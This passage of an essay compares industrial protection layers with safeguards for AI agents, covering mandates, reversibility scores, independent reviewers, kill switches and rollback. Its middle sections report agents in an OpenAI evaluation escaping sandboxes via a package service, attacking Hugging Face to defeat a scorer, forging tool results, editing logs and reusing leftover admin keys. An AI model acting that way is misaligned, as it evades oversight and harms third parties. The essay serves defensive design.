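A payment mandate is a signed authorisation that fixes what an agent may buy, from which sellers, up to what price and until what date. The payment goes through only if it matches. This is tighter than a spending cap, because an agent with a mandate for printer paper from two suppliers can't spend the money on anything else. The seller, price and date are easy to check, but somebody or something has to judge whether a chair fits a description such as "a comfortable office chair". The mandate covers only the payment, so the agent could still insult the supplier,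 or give it the department's internal price list while asking for a discount.

Most of an agent's actions have no price. The department can cap the agent's emails at 20 a day, but all 20 could be polite reminders, or one could accidentally accept a contract.

### Scoring actions by reversibility

If software can't measure how large an action is, it might at least estimate whether anyone can undo it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into three classes. Some don't change the outside world. Some are reversible, meaning a second action can put everything back as it was. The rest are irreversible, with no remedy or only one that costs too much. The paper treats the reversible share of a task as a property of the task's tools, which a company can know before the task starts.

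That is plausible for a tool that does one thing, but for a shell, the class depends on what the agent types. Waghmare and Sufi take the inputs into account, so the same file-editing tool can be harmless when the agent previews a change and riskier when it saves it. Their scale runs from R0, for actions that change nothing, to R4, for actions that nobody can undo. R1 requires that someone can restore the old state exactly, and R2 allows a small difference that the user accepts. R4 also covers anything deliberately sent to outsiders, even if the agent can delete the message later, and any call that the software doesn't recognise.

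Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools that agents can connect to. Of these, 333 only read data, and 115 of the other 203 (57%) were R4. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible. That share can be much lower because Anthropic counted each use of a tool rather than each tool, and an agent may edit a file 100 times for every email it sends. The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls in the sample.

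The ratings are unreliable. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of those ratings matched the original class, and 67 were higher. The disagreements were partly about whether to count an outsider who might have seen the change and about who would have to carry out the repair, questions that don't arise when two engineers read a valve position.

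*POLAR* (2026) turns reversibility into a number. If a later action can make up for an earlier one, the score is

φ = w·(1 − l)

where w is a weight for the link between the two actions and l is a weight for the kind of loss that remains. With w = 1 and l = 0.2, a booking that the agent can cancel for a fee would score 0.8. An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0. *POLAR* also keeps a cumulative loss over a sequence of actions, which is the equivalent of the running total for spending. The weights come from annotations, so a score of 0.8 is a summary of someone's judgement. Nobody can check it against the world as an engineer can check K.

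A reversible action can also do a lot of damage. PocketOS got its data back, but it had a 30-hour outage and worked from a three-month-old backup for two days while its founder helped customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. A reversibility score would be most useful if it were used to choose which actions need a person, alongside a cap on how many of the others an agent can take.

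### When harmless actions combine

Individually permitted actions can combine badly in a plant too. Suppose the flows into and out of a vessel may each be between 40 and 50 litres a minute. With 50 going in and 40 coming out, both flows are within range, but the vessel gains 10 litres a minute. If it has room for 600 litres, it overflows after an hour. An engineer finds this by checking the four combinations of highest and lowest flow, then adds a limit on the liquid level.

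An agent with 10 tools can call them in 10²⁰ different sequences over 20 steps, not counting variations in the inputs. No one can check every sequence, and the harmful ones don't lie at the extremes of a range, where a few tests could find them.

For example, an agent might read a customer list and then open a web page. Both actions only read data, but if the agent puts the list into the web address it requests, the site's owner receives the list. Anthropic's analysis of tool calls would miss this, because it assessed each call separately and couldn't reconstruct the sequence. Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately split a harmful job into parts that each look innocent.

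Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for this case. Once an agent has read any data, every later action that could send data out counts as R4 and needs approval, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of an older Claude model in which planted instructions had misled the agent. The rule would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 runs where they could identify that action. A simpler rule requiring approval before every change would have done so in 18. In the other 11, the first rule would have required approval only because it treats a web page request as a way to send data out.

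The rule depends only on what kinds of action came before, not on whether the outgoing message contains the list, so software can enforce it as reliably as a move limit. It added just nine prompts across 1,209 ordinary runs. But the total would have been 1,904 approval prompts in 8,761 calls, about 22%, and people who see that many prompts stop reading them. An agent that moves between an inbox and the web all day would presumably trigger the rule more often than these test tasks did. These figures also come from a replay in which nobody answered the prompts, and the rule covers only the one harmful combination its designers had in mind.

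### An agent with a fixed list of actions

An agent that has only a few typed tools does have a fixed action space. In a typed tool, each input must be a certain kind of value, such as a whole number from 1 to 50 or an item from a list. The purchasing department could give its agent one tool for acting:

request refund (order, amount, reason)

If there are 200 open orders, 50 possible whole-dollar amounts and five standard reasons, the agent can choose from 200 × 50 × 5 = 50,000 requests. Software can check each request against the price paid and allow only one per order. Even if the agent made the worst possible request for every order, it would ask for $10,000 in total. The department can calculate this limit before the agent starts, without predicting its behaviour.

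The tool also limits leaks. Each request is one of 50,000 options, so it conveys at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 16 bits, about as much as two typed characters. An agent tricked into revealing the customer list would need thousands of requests, but it has only 200.

Such an agent can still ask for the wrong refund, and it can't reply when a shop asks for a photograph, argue about a disputed case, or deal with a shop that accepts requests only by email. If the department adds a free-text box for these cases, the agent can again make promises or threats, and the count of possible actions no longer shows how limited the agent is. The cases that need free text also take employees the most time, and an ordinary program might handle the rest nearly as well as the agent.

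The narrow version uses the language model to make sense of a badly scanned receipt or a rambling email and then choose among actions that software can check. This division seems the most promising way to keep an agent's actions small, because the agent can take in many kinds of information but can affect other people in only a few ways. It also lets the department extend the agent's authority in steps, as the plant did. The department can raise the maximum amount from $50 to $100, or add a second tool after the first has a good record, much as engineers let the column's controller move the reflux once it had managed the temperature.

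Somebody has to design and test each of those tools, and people use general agents in large part to avoid that work.

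## What limits the damage when an agent's permissions fail?

Ranges, move limits and narrow tools protect a process only while the software that enforces them works. If a programming error removes the limits on the distillation column's steam valve and the controller opens the valve fully, several other things can still keep the vessel from bursting. Most of them share no software with the controller.

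### What is left when the limits fail on a column

The size of the valve and boiler limits how much steam can flow even when the valve is fully open, so engineers can work out the worst case before anyone builds the column. The column also responds slowly. If its pressure is normally 1.5 bar and rises by 0.1 bar a minute with the valve open, an operator has ten minutes before it reaches the 2.5 bar limit, at which the safety instrumented system cuts the steam. An interlock may cut it sooner, for instance if cooling water stops flowing to the condenser.

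If the steam stays on, the pressure reaches 3 bar five minutes later, and a relief valve opens. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure overcomes it, so the valve needs no electricity, sensor or program. It must be large enough for the steam coming in. If someone later fits a bigger steam valve, the relief valve may be too small. This is one reason AIChE lists management of change among the seven core attributes of an independent protection layer.

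To estimate how often all this fails, engineers multiply the yearly frequency of the original fault by the probability that each layer fails when needed:

f = f₀ · p₁ · p₂

Suppose the controller drives the pressure up once in ten years, and the safety system and the relief valve each fail once in 100 demands. Both fail once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01), so the vessel is at risk about once in 100,000 years, a level of safety that nobody could demonstrate for either of these fairly ordinary devices alone.

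The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent. According to the process safety firm Primatech, a layer must work regardless of what started the problem or what made another layer fail. The ordinary control system gets little credit under this rule. The consultancy Kenexis says the process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, lets engineers count it as reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most. Kenexis consultant Ed Marszal says a standby copy of the control system isn't redundancy, presumably because the copy would run the same faulty logic.

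### When one cause defeats both layers

ABB gives the example of redundant transmitters that all have the same calibration error. On the column, a technician might calibrate the controller's pressure sensor and the safety system's sensor against the same faulty gauge, so that both read 1 bar too low. At a true pressure of 3 bar, the safety system would read 2 bar and do nothing. Only the relief valve, which doesn't use a sensor, would still work.

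A standard way to allow for this uses a number called the beta factor, β, the share of a layer's failures whose cause also disables the other layer. If each layer fails with probability p, then roughly

P(both fail) = β·p + [(1 − β)·p]²

For two layers that each fail once in 100 demands, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both layers fail |
| --- | --- |
| None | Once in 10,000 demands |
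| 1% | Once in about 5,000 |
| 10% | Once in about 925 |
| All | Once in 100 |

If the layers have 10% of their failures in common, adding a third layer with the same weakness barely helps, because all three still fail together about once in 1,000 demands. Replacing one sensor with a different type would help more if it cut the common share to 1%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems safe. Ten methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail at once one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together. They compare seven methods theoretically and tentatively conclude that many weaknesses are common to several of them.

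### What surrounds an agent

The outer limits on the purchasing department's refund agent are mostly software, though some of that software runs on systems well separated from the agent. The agent has no physical safeguard like a vessel or relief valve.

| Safeguard | What it limits | How the agent could still affect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | Which files and programs the agent can reach | The agent's code runs on the machine that confines it |
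| Network isolation | Which outside systems it can contact | Through any service that the isolation leaves reachable |
| Separate credentials | What other systems will let it do | By finding a more powerful key |
| Policy checks outside the agent's process | Which tool calls go through | By wording a harmful call so that it passes |
| Global stop | How long it can continue | By hiding the evidence that would make someone use it |

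The table leaves out instructions in the agent's prompt because they work only if the agent follows them. The gateway that AWS proposes is better because it is a separate program. But it checks the text of a call, which the agent wrote, while the column's safety system reads the pressure from its own sensor.

A company can get closer to the plant's arrangement by putting limits in the systems the agent acts on. A mail server can count the messages the agent sends, and a database can reject deletions from a particular account. Neither check depends on what the agent reports. Both stay independent only if the agent can't obtain an administrator's key, and the PocketOS agent in effect obtained one.

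Running an agent on a computer with no network connection comes closest to a physical limit on the damage it can do. But an agent that handles refunds needs to connect to the shops, and every connection is also a possible way out. For agents that control machines, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends emergency stops that keep working even if the model, the network or the coordinating software fails. A stop button inside the agent's own app wouldn't meet that standard.

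### Two AI reviewers are worth little more than one

Many companies add a second language model to check the agent's actions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a check should have blocked, to test how independent such checks are. One check was a set of 174 written rules that matched patterns in the text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

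The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% were missed by both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. With two judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% were missed by both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The rules and the judge come to about 2.1 layers, and the two judges to about 1.3. Some actions may simply be hard for any model to judge, and Yang couldn't separate this from faults that the models have in common.

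Making one layer more accurate didn't necessarily help the system as a whole. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by about a fifth but caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed. The original rules missed 52.9% of cases from an unfamiliar domain, so a layer can perform poorly even if it fails independently of the others.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is greater between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. Using a better reviewer from the agent's own developer may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same danger when AI writes, defends and tests software.

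Models still share some errors when we read their internal activity instead of their answers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), reading internal activity lowered the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came from greater accuracy, since the errors were at least as correlated as before.

Yang's test had no opponent who adapted to the gates. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did adapt to the controls around them.

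### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. According to its technical report, each run had its own sandbox, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary independently of the sandbox. The isolation was supposed to prevent uncontrolled contact with the internet and keep the agents' network activity visible. The agents weren't supposed to contact one another either. As in the UK AI Security Institute's test that month, the evaluators had turned off some safety filters.

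The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that supplied packages. Agents got around several safeguards through this one service. They used it to leave messages for each other and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

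METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices, along with a researcher from the safety lab Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

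Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for another way to pass and soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR believes OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat.

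OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), partly reconciles the two accounts. The most common motive in the agents' reasoning was to learn about the scorer, but some agents wanted particular solutions, and others wanted credentials or infrastructure. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the exact proportions are uncertain. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

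Monitoring detected the agents' activity before the attack, but the response didn't stop them. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. Staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the service crashed, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It fixed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages and exploited a different flaw to get out.

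METR and Redwood didn't assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That suggests a useful safeguard was missing, but it doesn't show that anyone would have stopped the run in response to a flag. OpenAI's staff had already seen one warning and let the evaluation continue.

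### An agent can defeat the layers one at a time

In the incident, one agent got past two controls one after the other. It broke out of its sandbox, ran into the network controls, and then got past those through the package service. OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping and independent controls because agents would then have to get past all of them simultaneously, but the incident casts doubt on whether they would have to do so simultaneously.

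Suppose two independent layers of protection each let through one attempt in 100. An agent that must beat both in the same attempt needs 10,000 attempts on average. If it can keep what it gained by beating the first layer, it needs only about 200 attempts, 100 for each layer. If 700 agents share their discoveries, those 200 attempts average less than one per agent.

The product rule assumes that two layers fail independently. That is reasonable for worn springs but less so for a persistent agent with a task to finish, which, unlike a faulty steam controller, may search for a way around the relief valve. A company can recover some of the protection the rule predicts by automatically stopping every agent when one breaches the first layer. An agent would then have to get past the second layer before the stop took effect. Under such a policy, the alert on 27 June would have ended the evaluation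 unless someone with authority had deliberately restarted it.

### Speed and reach

In the invented column example, the operator had ten minutes before the safety system acted, and the system would have acted even if nobody had noticed the problem. The PocketOS agent did its damage in only nine seconds, so the important checks on an agent have to come before an action takes effect.

A slower attack gives people more time to respond, but only if they recognise what is happening. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

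A fire on a column mainly threatens the people and equipment nearby, although a large toxic release can travel further. Engineers can map who is at risk and plan an evacuation. Distance does not protect people from an agent in this way. Hugging Face had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation, yet its own defences became the last layer of protection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another, unnamed service.

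The potential damage also depends on how many copies of an agent are running. A plant has one controller on the column, and the steam supply limits the harm it can do. A company running 700 agents can limit each one's rate of action and still face a large attack if the agents cooperate. Rate caps, like spending caps, should therefore cover the whole group.

### Where software has the advantage

Software permissions can be more reliable than plant equipment and easier to test. A shut-off valve can leak or stick, and testing it fully means closing it, which interrupts production. If a database account lacks permission to delete records, the database will block its millionth attempt as reliably as its first, unless the software has a flaw or someone changes the setting. A company can test this every hour with almost no disruption.

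Permissions can also be set to expire, so that access ends even if no one notices a problem. Many shut-off valves close automatically when they lose power. Similarly, if an agent's credential lasts 15 minutes and only a system outside the agent can renew it, the agent loses access soon after renewal stops. This safeguard fails if the agent gains control of the system that issues credentials, as happened with OpenAI's package service, where agents could create new administrator keys for themselves.

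Another advantage is that an agent's actions can be logged completely, whereas nobody can record every detail of what happens inside a column. But the agent must not be able to alter the log. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts in the investigators' dataset contained false tool results that agents had deliberately produced. These cases were small tests and easy to spot. The agents also edited some action logs, but the investigators didn't see them succeed in changing the original records behind the transcripts. This gives some support for separate logging, at least in the week they studied.

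Before a company can switch off an agent everywhere with one command, it has to find all the copies and whatever they left behind. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July and reported that the research model's workloads were shut down by 23 July, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 19 July, agents running a different model had regained administrator access with keys left over from the earlier activity. The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends secure decommissioning as well as a kill switch, because access that remains after an agent is shut down is a separate risk.

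*Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* notes that many processes have protection layers that depend on each other to some extent. Treating these layers as independent overestimates a plant's protection, but they still deserve some credit. The same probably applies to an agent's sandbox and gateway, which can reduce the risk substantially even when a company has no basis for multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

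### What governments recommend

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. They recommend failsafe mechanisms that return a process to ordinary automation or manual control when performance thresholds are crossed. They also recommend that plants send data out to an AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. A system that only receives a copy of the pressure readings can give advice but can't operate the steam valve.

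The guidance is voluntary and doesn't expressly require a safety instrumented system separate from the AI, though its advice on failsafes suggests having one, and plants may already need one under other rules. But CISA and ASD's ACSC also list "maintaining a known safe state" among the possible uses of small predictive models in local controllers. An engineer who follows that example would still need separate protection in case the model is wrong.

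In May 2026, six agencies, including ASD's ACSC, issued broader advice on AI agents in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them after failures. It also recommends overlapping security layers, constraints that agents can't override, short-lived credentials, several independent monitoring systems, and isolation that prevents agents from writing to logs. For agents that work outside plants, these measures are the closest official counterpart to a plant's protection layers.

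Two of the recommendations could weaken that independence. The agencies want a central point to authorise every request, which makes the rules consistent and revocation faster, but a flaw there would affect every agent at once. They also suggest having multiple agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but on Yang's figures, a company would usually gain more by pairing one AI reviewer with written rules than by adding a second AI reviewer.

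## What takes over when the agent is switched off?

A global stop can revoke an agent's access within seconds, but someone or something still has to handle the work the agent leaves behind. On a distillation column, the PID loops and the operator take over, and engineers design that handover before they let the new controller act.

### How a column changes hands

A supervisory controller on a separate server can crash without anyone in the control room noticing. *Advancing System 800xA* (Gallestey, Lundh and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual remedy, a "heartbeat" signal that shows the controller is still running. It might be a counter that goes up by one every ten seconds. If the counter stops for 30 seconds, the plant's control system ignores the server and leaves the column to the PID loops and the operator.

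A heartbeat shows only that the program is running. A controller that reads a stuck level gauge can keep sending a normal heartbeat while it empties the vessel.

The handover must also avoid a sudden jump. If the steam valve is at 45% and the idle controller has calculated 52%, the valve will move seven points at the switch. Yokogawa's *Automatic Backup for PLC's* describes a small standby controller that prevents this. While the main controller works, the standby passes the main controller's output to the valve and copies that output and the setpoint. When a signal from the main controller shows a failure, the standby takes over from the copied values. It also sends its own output back so the main controller can later resume without a jump. MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer* shows the same method in simulation software, where an idle PID controller tracks the output of the active one.

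For loops with no standby, *UFC 3-430-11*, a set of US military design criteria, requires the controller to switch to manual, hold its last output and raise an alarm. Holding the last output is safe only if the process was steady. Control Global's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024) describes a fired heater whose fuel gas varied widely during start-up. The measured temperature went above the controller's configured range, so the controller treated the reading as faulty, switched to manual and left the fuel valve open far enough for the temperature to keep rising. Nobody noticed during the busy start-up, and the heater nearly burnt even though the fallback had worked as configured.

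An agent can send a heartbeat too, but tracking it is much harder because a standby controller needs to copy only a few numbers. Whoever takes over a purchase from an agent needs to know what it has bought, what it has promised the supplier and why it chose that supplier.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

A heartbeat detects a controller that has stopped, but not one that is running badly. To handle a badly running controller, engineers can use the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), a thesis that Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Simplex has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them.

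In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with the example of sorting a list. A fast program may rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. Software then checks that the list is in order, which takes little time. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

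Often nobody can check whether a command to a physical process is correct, but it is enough to know that the simple controller could still keep the process safe afterwards. Yang, Islam and colleagues call the set of states from which it can do so the recoverable region, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. The switch has to hand control to the simple controller before the process leaves this region.

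Suppose a tank overflows at 10 m, its level can rise by 0.1 m a minute, and the backup needs 5 minutes to stop the rise. The level could gain another 0.5 m after the switch, so the switch must act by

10 − 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 m

Any further delay or error lowers the limit. These complications add up from row to row:

| Complication | Further rise to allow for | Switch by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 m | 9.5 m |
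| Software checks the level only once a minute | 0.1 m | 9.4 m |
| The gauge may read 0.1 m too low | 0.1 m | 9.3 m |
| The backup is a person who needs 10 minutes to reach the valve | 1.0 m | 8.3 m |

A slow fallback therefore narrows the new controller's operating range. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777. Its main flight controller is more capable than its backup, which uses control laws developed for the older 747. For the backup to be useful, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the older control laws can handle.

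### What an agent's fallback would need

The tank calculation needs a simple controller that is good enough for safety, a known set of states from which that controller can recover, a measurable state, and enough time to switch. Agents working on specialised engineering problems may have all four. *GURU* (2026) describes a system in which learned agents do the work, a rules engine supervises them, and validated solvers or collision-avoidance algorithms are the fallback. But people often use a general agent because no simple method does the task. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting ideas like Simplex to language models as an open question.

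The simple controller doesn't have to do the task well, though. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), safe controllers typically perform a simple halt or a classical control action. If an agent is sorting old receipts, halting is a good fallback because nothing gets worse while the receipts are left unsorted.

A purchase with a deadline is harder. Suppose the purchasing department's agent buys machine parts from a supplier that reserves them for 24 hours in return for an $800 deposit. If no order arrives in that time, the supplier releases the parts and keeps the deposit. The agent normally orders within minutes of paying. If it stops after paying but before ordering, an employee needs 20 minutes to check the details and place the order.

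The employee can finish 24 orders in an eight-hour shift. So on most weekdays, the department can recover from a sudden stop without losing a deposit, as long as the agent never has more than 24 deposits waiting for an order. On a Friday evening the limit is zero, because nobody works until Monday.

This is a recoverable region for an agent, and software can enforce it by refusing the next payment. The department can calculate this region because it knows the deadline and the remaining steps, but it has no comparable number for how many awkward emails a supplier will tolerate. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a check on agents' changes to cloud systems, acknowledges a similar gap. Software shields for conventional controllers usually enforce formal limits on a state, while the paper's check makes only a probabilistic judgement of what a proposed change means.

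Measuring the state can also fail when it is most needed. If the bank's website returns an error, the deposit may still have gone through. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error message alone doesn't prove that nothing happened.

The tank approaches its limit gradually, but an agent can leave the recoverable region with one command, so the switch has to examine each command before it runs, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Sha's rule still applies. The switch should reject any command that might lead to a state the fallback can't handle and give the others the benefit of the doubt.

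### A deposit paid and no order placed

Suppose the department switches the agent off just after it has paid one deposit. It has six possible fallbacks:

| Fallback | What it does about the parts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping | Nothing, so the deposit is lost after 24 hours | Safe only if nothing is half-finished |
| Previous model version | Reads the log and places the order | May share the fault that caused the stop |
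| Scripted workflow | Submits a standard order form | Can't deal with an unusual request |
| Employee | Places the order or asks for more time | Has to be available and know what happened |
| Restored snapshot | Returns the department's own files to their earlier state | The supplier still has the money |
| Compensating action | Asks for the deposit back | The supplier can refuse |

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case. A user's agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

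Bhatia and Neuman want the system to ask the user to make that choice before it gives up, but they acknowledge that the user may be asleep or offline. Waiting for an answer is also risky if the agent may be compromised. The system should at least freeze the agent while it waits, and the 24 hours keep running during the freeze.

The law gives little guidance on this. The EU's AI Act requires that people can bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds that such rules rarely specify what counts as safe. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further than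 most. It includes the ability to reverse an agent's actions in the ability to interrupt it, and makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing them when necessary. Reversing the deposit, though, would still require the supplier's cooperation.

**A previous version.** When an agent's safety score falls too low, the system that AWS describes redeploys the last version that passed its tests. This is quick and keeps most of the agent's abilities. But those tests normally start at the beginning of a task, and the old version may have to take over partway through one.

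*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) tested how much this matters for models that control simulated robots and were trained not to perform a forbidden task, such as switching on a stove. Some behaved well when they controlled the robot from the start. But when they took over from a model that had already begun the task, they switched the stove on in nearly every early takeover and in every midway takeover. Other models left a task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

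Liu and colleagues then trained a model to hold still at every stage of a forbidden task, not only at the start. After takeover, it completed the forbidden tasks in 1.3% of cases, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and dropped nothing. They used the method only on tasks where a scripted hold had already proved acceptable. Holding still would not save the deposit, but the department can copy the test by stopping the agent after each step of a mock purchase and checking what the fallback does from there.

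**A scripted workflow** could take over: a simple program could look for deposits without orders and submit the standard form, but it first has to find out what has already happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents recover from faults at different moments, using simulated business systems. The figures below cover four workflows with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, and include only trials in which the agent could do the task when nothing went wrong.

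| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Change made, confirmation lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with a label that helps some servers spot duplicates | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

When the confirmation of a completed action was lost, retrying often duplicated the action, such as by making a second deposit. Across all 12 test workflows, Gemini 3.8 Flash caused duplicates in 66% of such trials when it simply retried.

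The best remedy was for the servers receiving the requests to recognise repeats. When every server did this, the two models caused no duplicates and recovered in 97% of trials, compared with 33% when only some servers did. The purchasing department can choose suppliers and banks whose servers recognise repeats, but it can't add this feature to their systems.

Faults partway through a change were much harder to recover from. Checking before acting rescued only one of the four workflows. In another, a leftover lock file blocked all further work, and the agent had no permitted way to repair it. Sah and colleagues gave the recovery methods no special repair instructions, so the low scores show the limits of general-purpose recovery, and a script written for one workflow could do better.

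### Undoing what the agent did

Damage confined to files is easier to undo than damage to a plant, because a company can keep exact copies of the files and restore them cheaply.

Restoring a copy can still destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then added a later edit by someone else, and compared ways of undoing the agent's change. Restoring the whole earlier copy erased the later work every time. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits changed the same line, the software left the decision to a person. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since.

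Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The third condition rules out an exact restoration once a message has been sent.

A company can also restore the agent's own memory. *Revisable by Design* notes that this is always possible, while the outside world can be rolled back only partly. So if the department restores the agent to its state before the payment, the agent won't remember paying and may pay again. Bhatia and Neuman add that a restored agent may word its request slightly differently, so a server that checks for exact repeats could miss the duplicate.

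Recent systems try to keep what the agent has learned. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's memory and its working environment together, then adds information from the failed attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent can ask to return to an earlier state, and it keeps a lesson about its mistake. In the parts example, the most important lesson would be that the supplier already has $800.

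Compensating actions deal with effects that restoring a snapshot can't undo, so *Mnemosyne* (2026) uses both. The method comes from databases, where a "saga" is a series of steps, each with its own compensating action. The software undoes the steps in reverse order. If the agent has booked a delivery slot and then paid the deposit, the software asks for the deposit back, then cancels the slot. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) looks for a suitable compensating action for each of an agent's tools. *POLAR* describes another system, STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken.

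A remedy is itself an action, so it needs permission and can fail. A global stop that blocks every tool call, like the emergency rule AWS describes, also blocks remedies such as requesting a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a rule permitting an action should also permit its remedy. Bhatia and Neuman would attach the remedy to the agent's credential, so that it is passed along with the permission when one company's agent hands work to another's. In either case, something other than the stopped agent should carry out the remedy, using its own narrow permission.

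Developers who can easily undo an agent's mistakes may also become careless and let it guess more often, Bhatia and Neuman suggest, though nobody has measured this effect in agents. The two propose permanently lowering an agent's reputation whenever it triggers a remedy but, like Sato's precision score, this would favour an agent that leaves its mistakes alone. It would be fairer to count the original mistake, whether or not anyone repaired it.

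Work on undo is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had one that could undo effects on the outside world.

### Preparing the way out first

If the supplier accepts orders before payment, the department can avoid much of this trouble by having the agent order first and pay on invoice. A stop between the two steps then leaves an unpaid bill, which an employee can settle the following week.

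If the supplier insists on a deposit, the agent can fill in the order form before it pays. The payment goes through only after software has checked the form and saved it where the agent can't change it. If the agent stops at that point, a short script submits the saved form.

*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to physical systems. It drops the usual Simplex requirement that engineers prove in advance that the simple controller works. Instead, the software stores a series of commands it has already checked and falls back on them if the next proposal fails the check. This suits agents fairly well, since the department only needs a tested way to finish or abandon the purchase in progress, not a simple program that can do every purchase.

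The method works only when someone can write down the remaining steps in advance. If the agent is switched off halfway through negotiating a discount, the next step depends on the supplier's reply. A person then has to take over, or the script has to send a message asking the supplier to wait.

### Keeping the fallback ready

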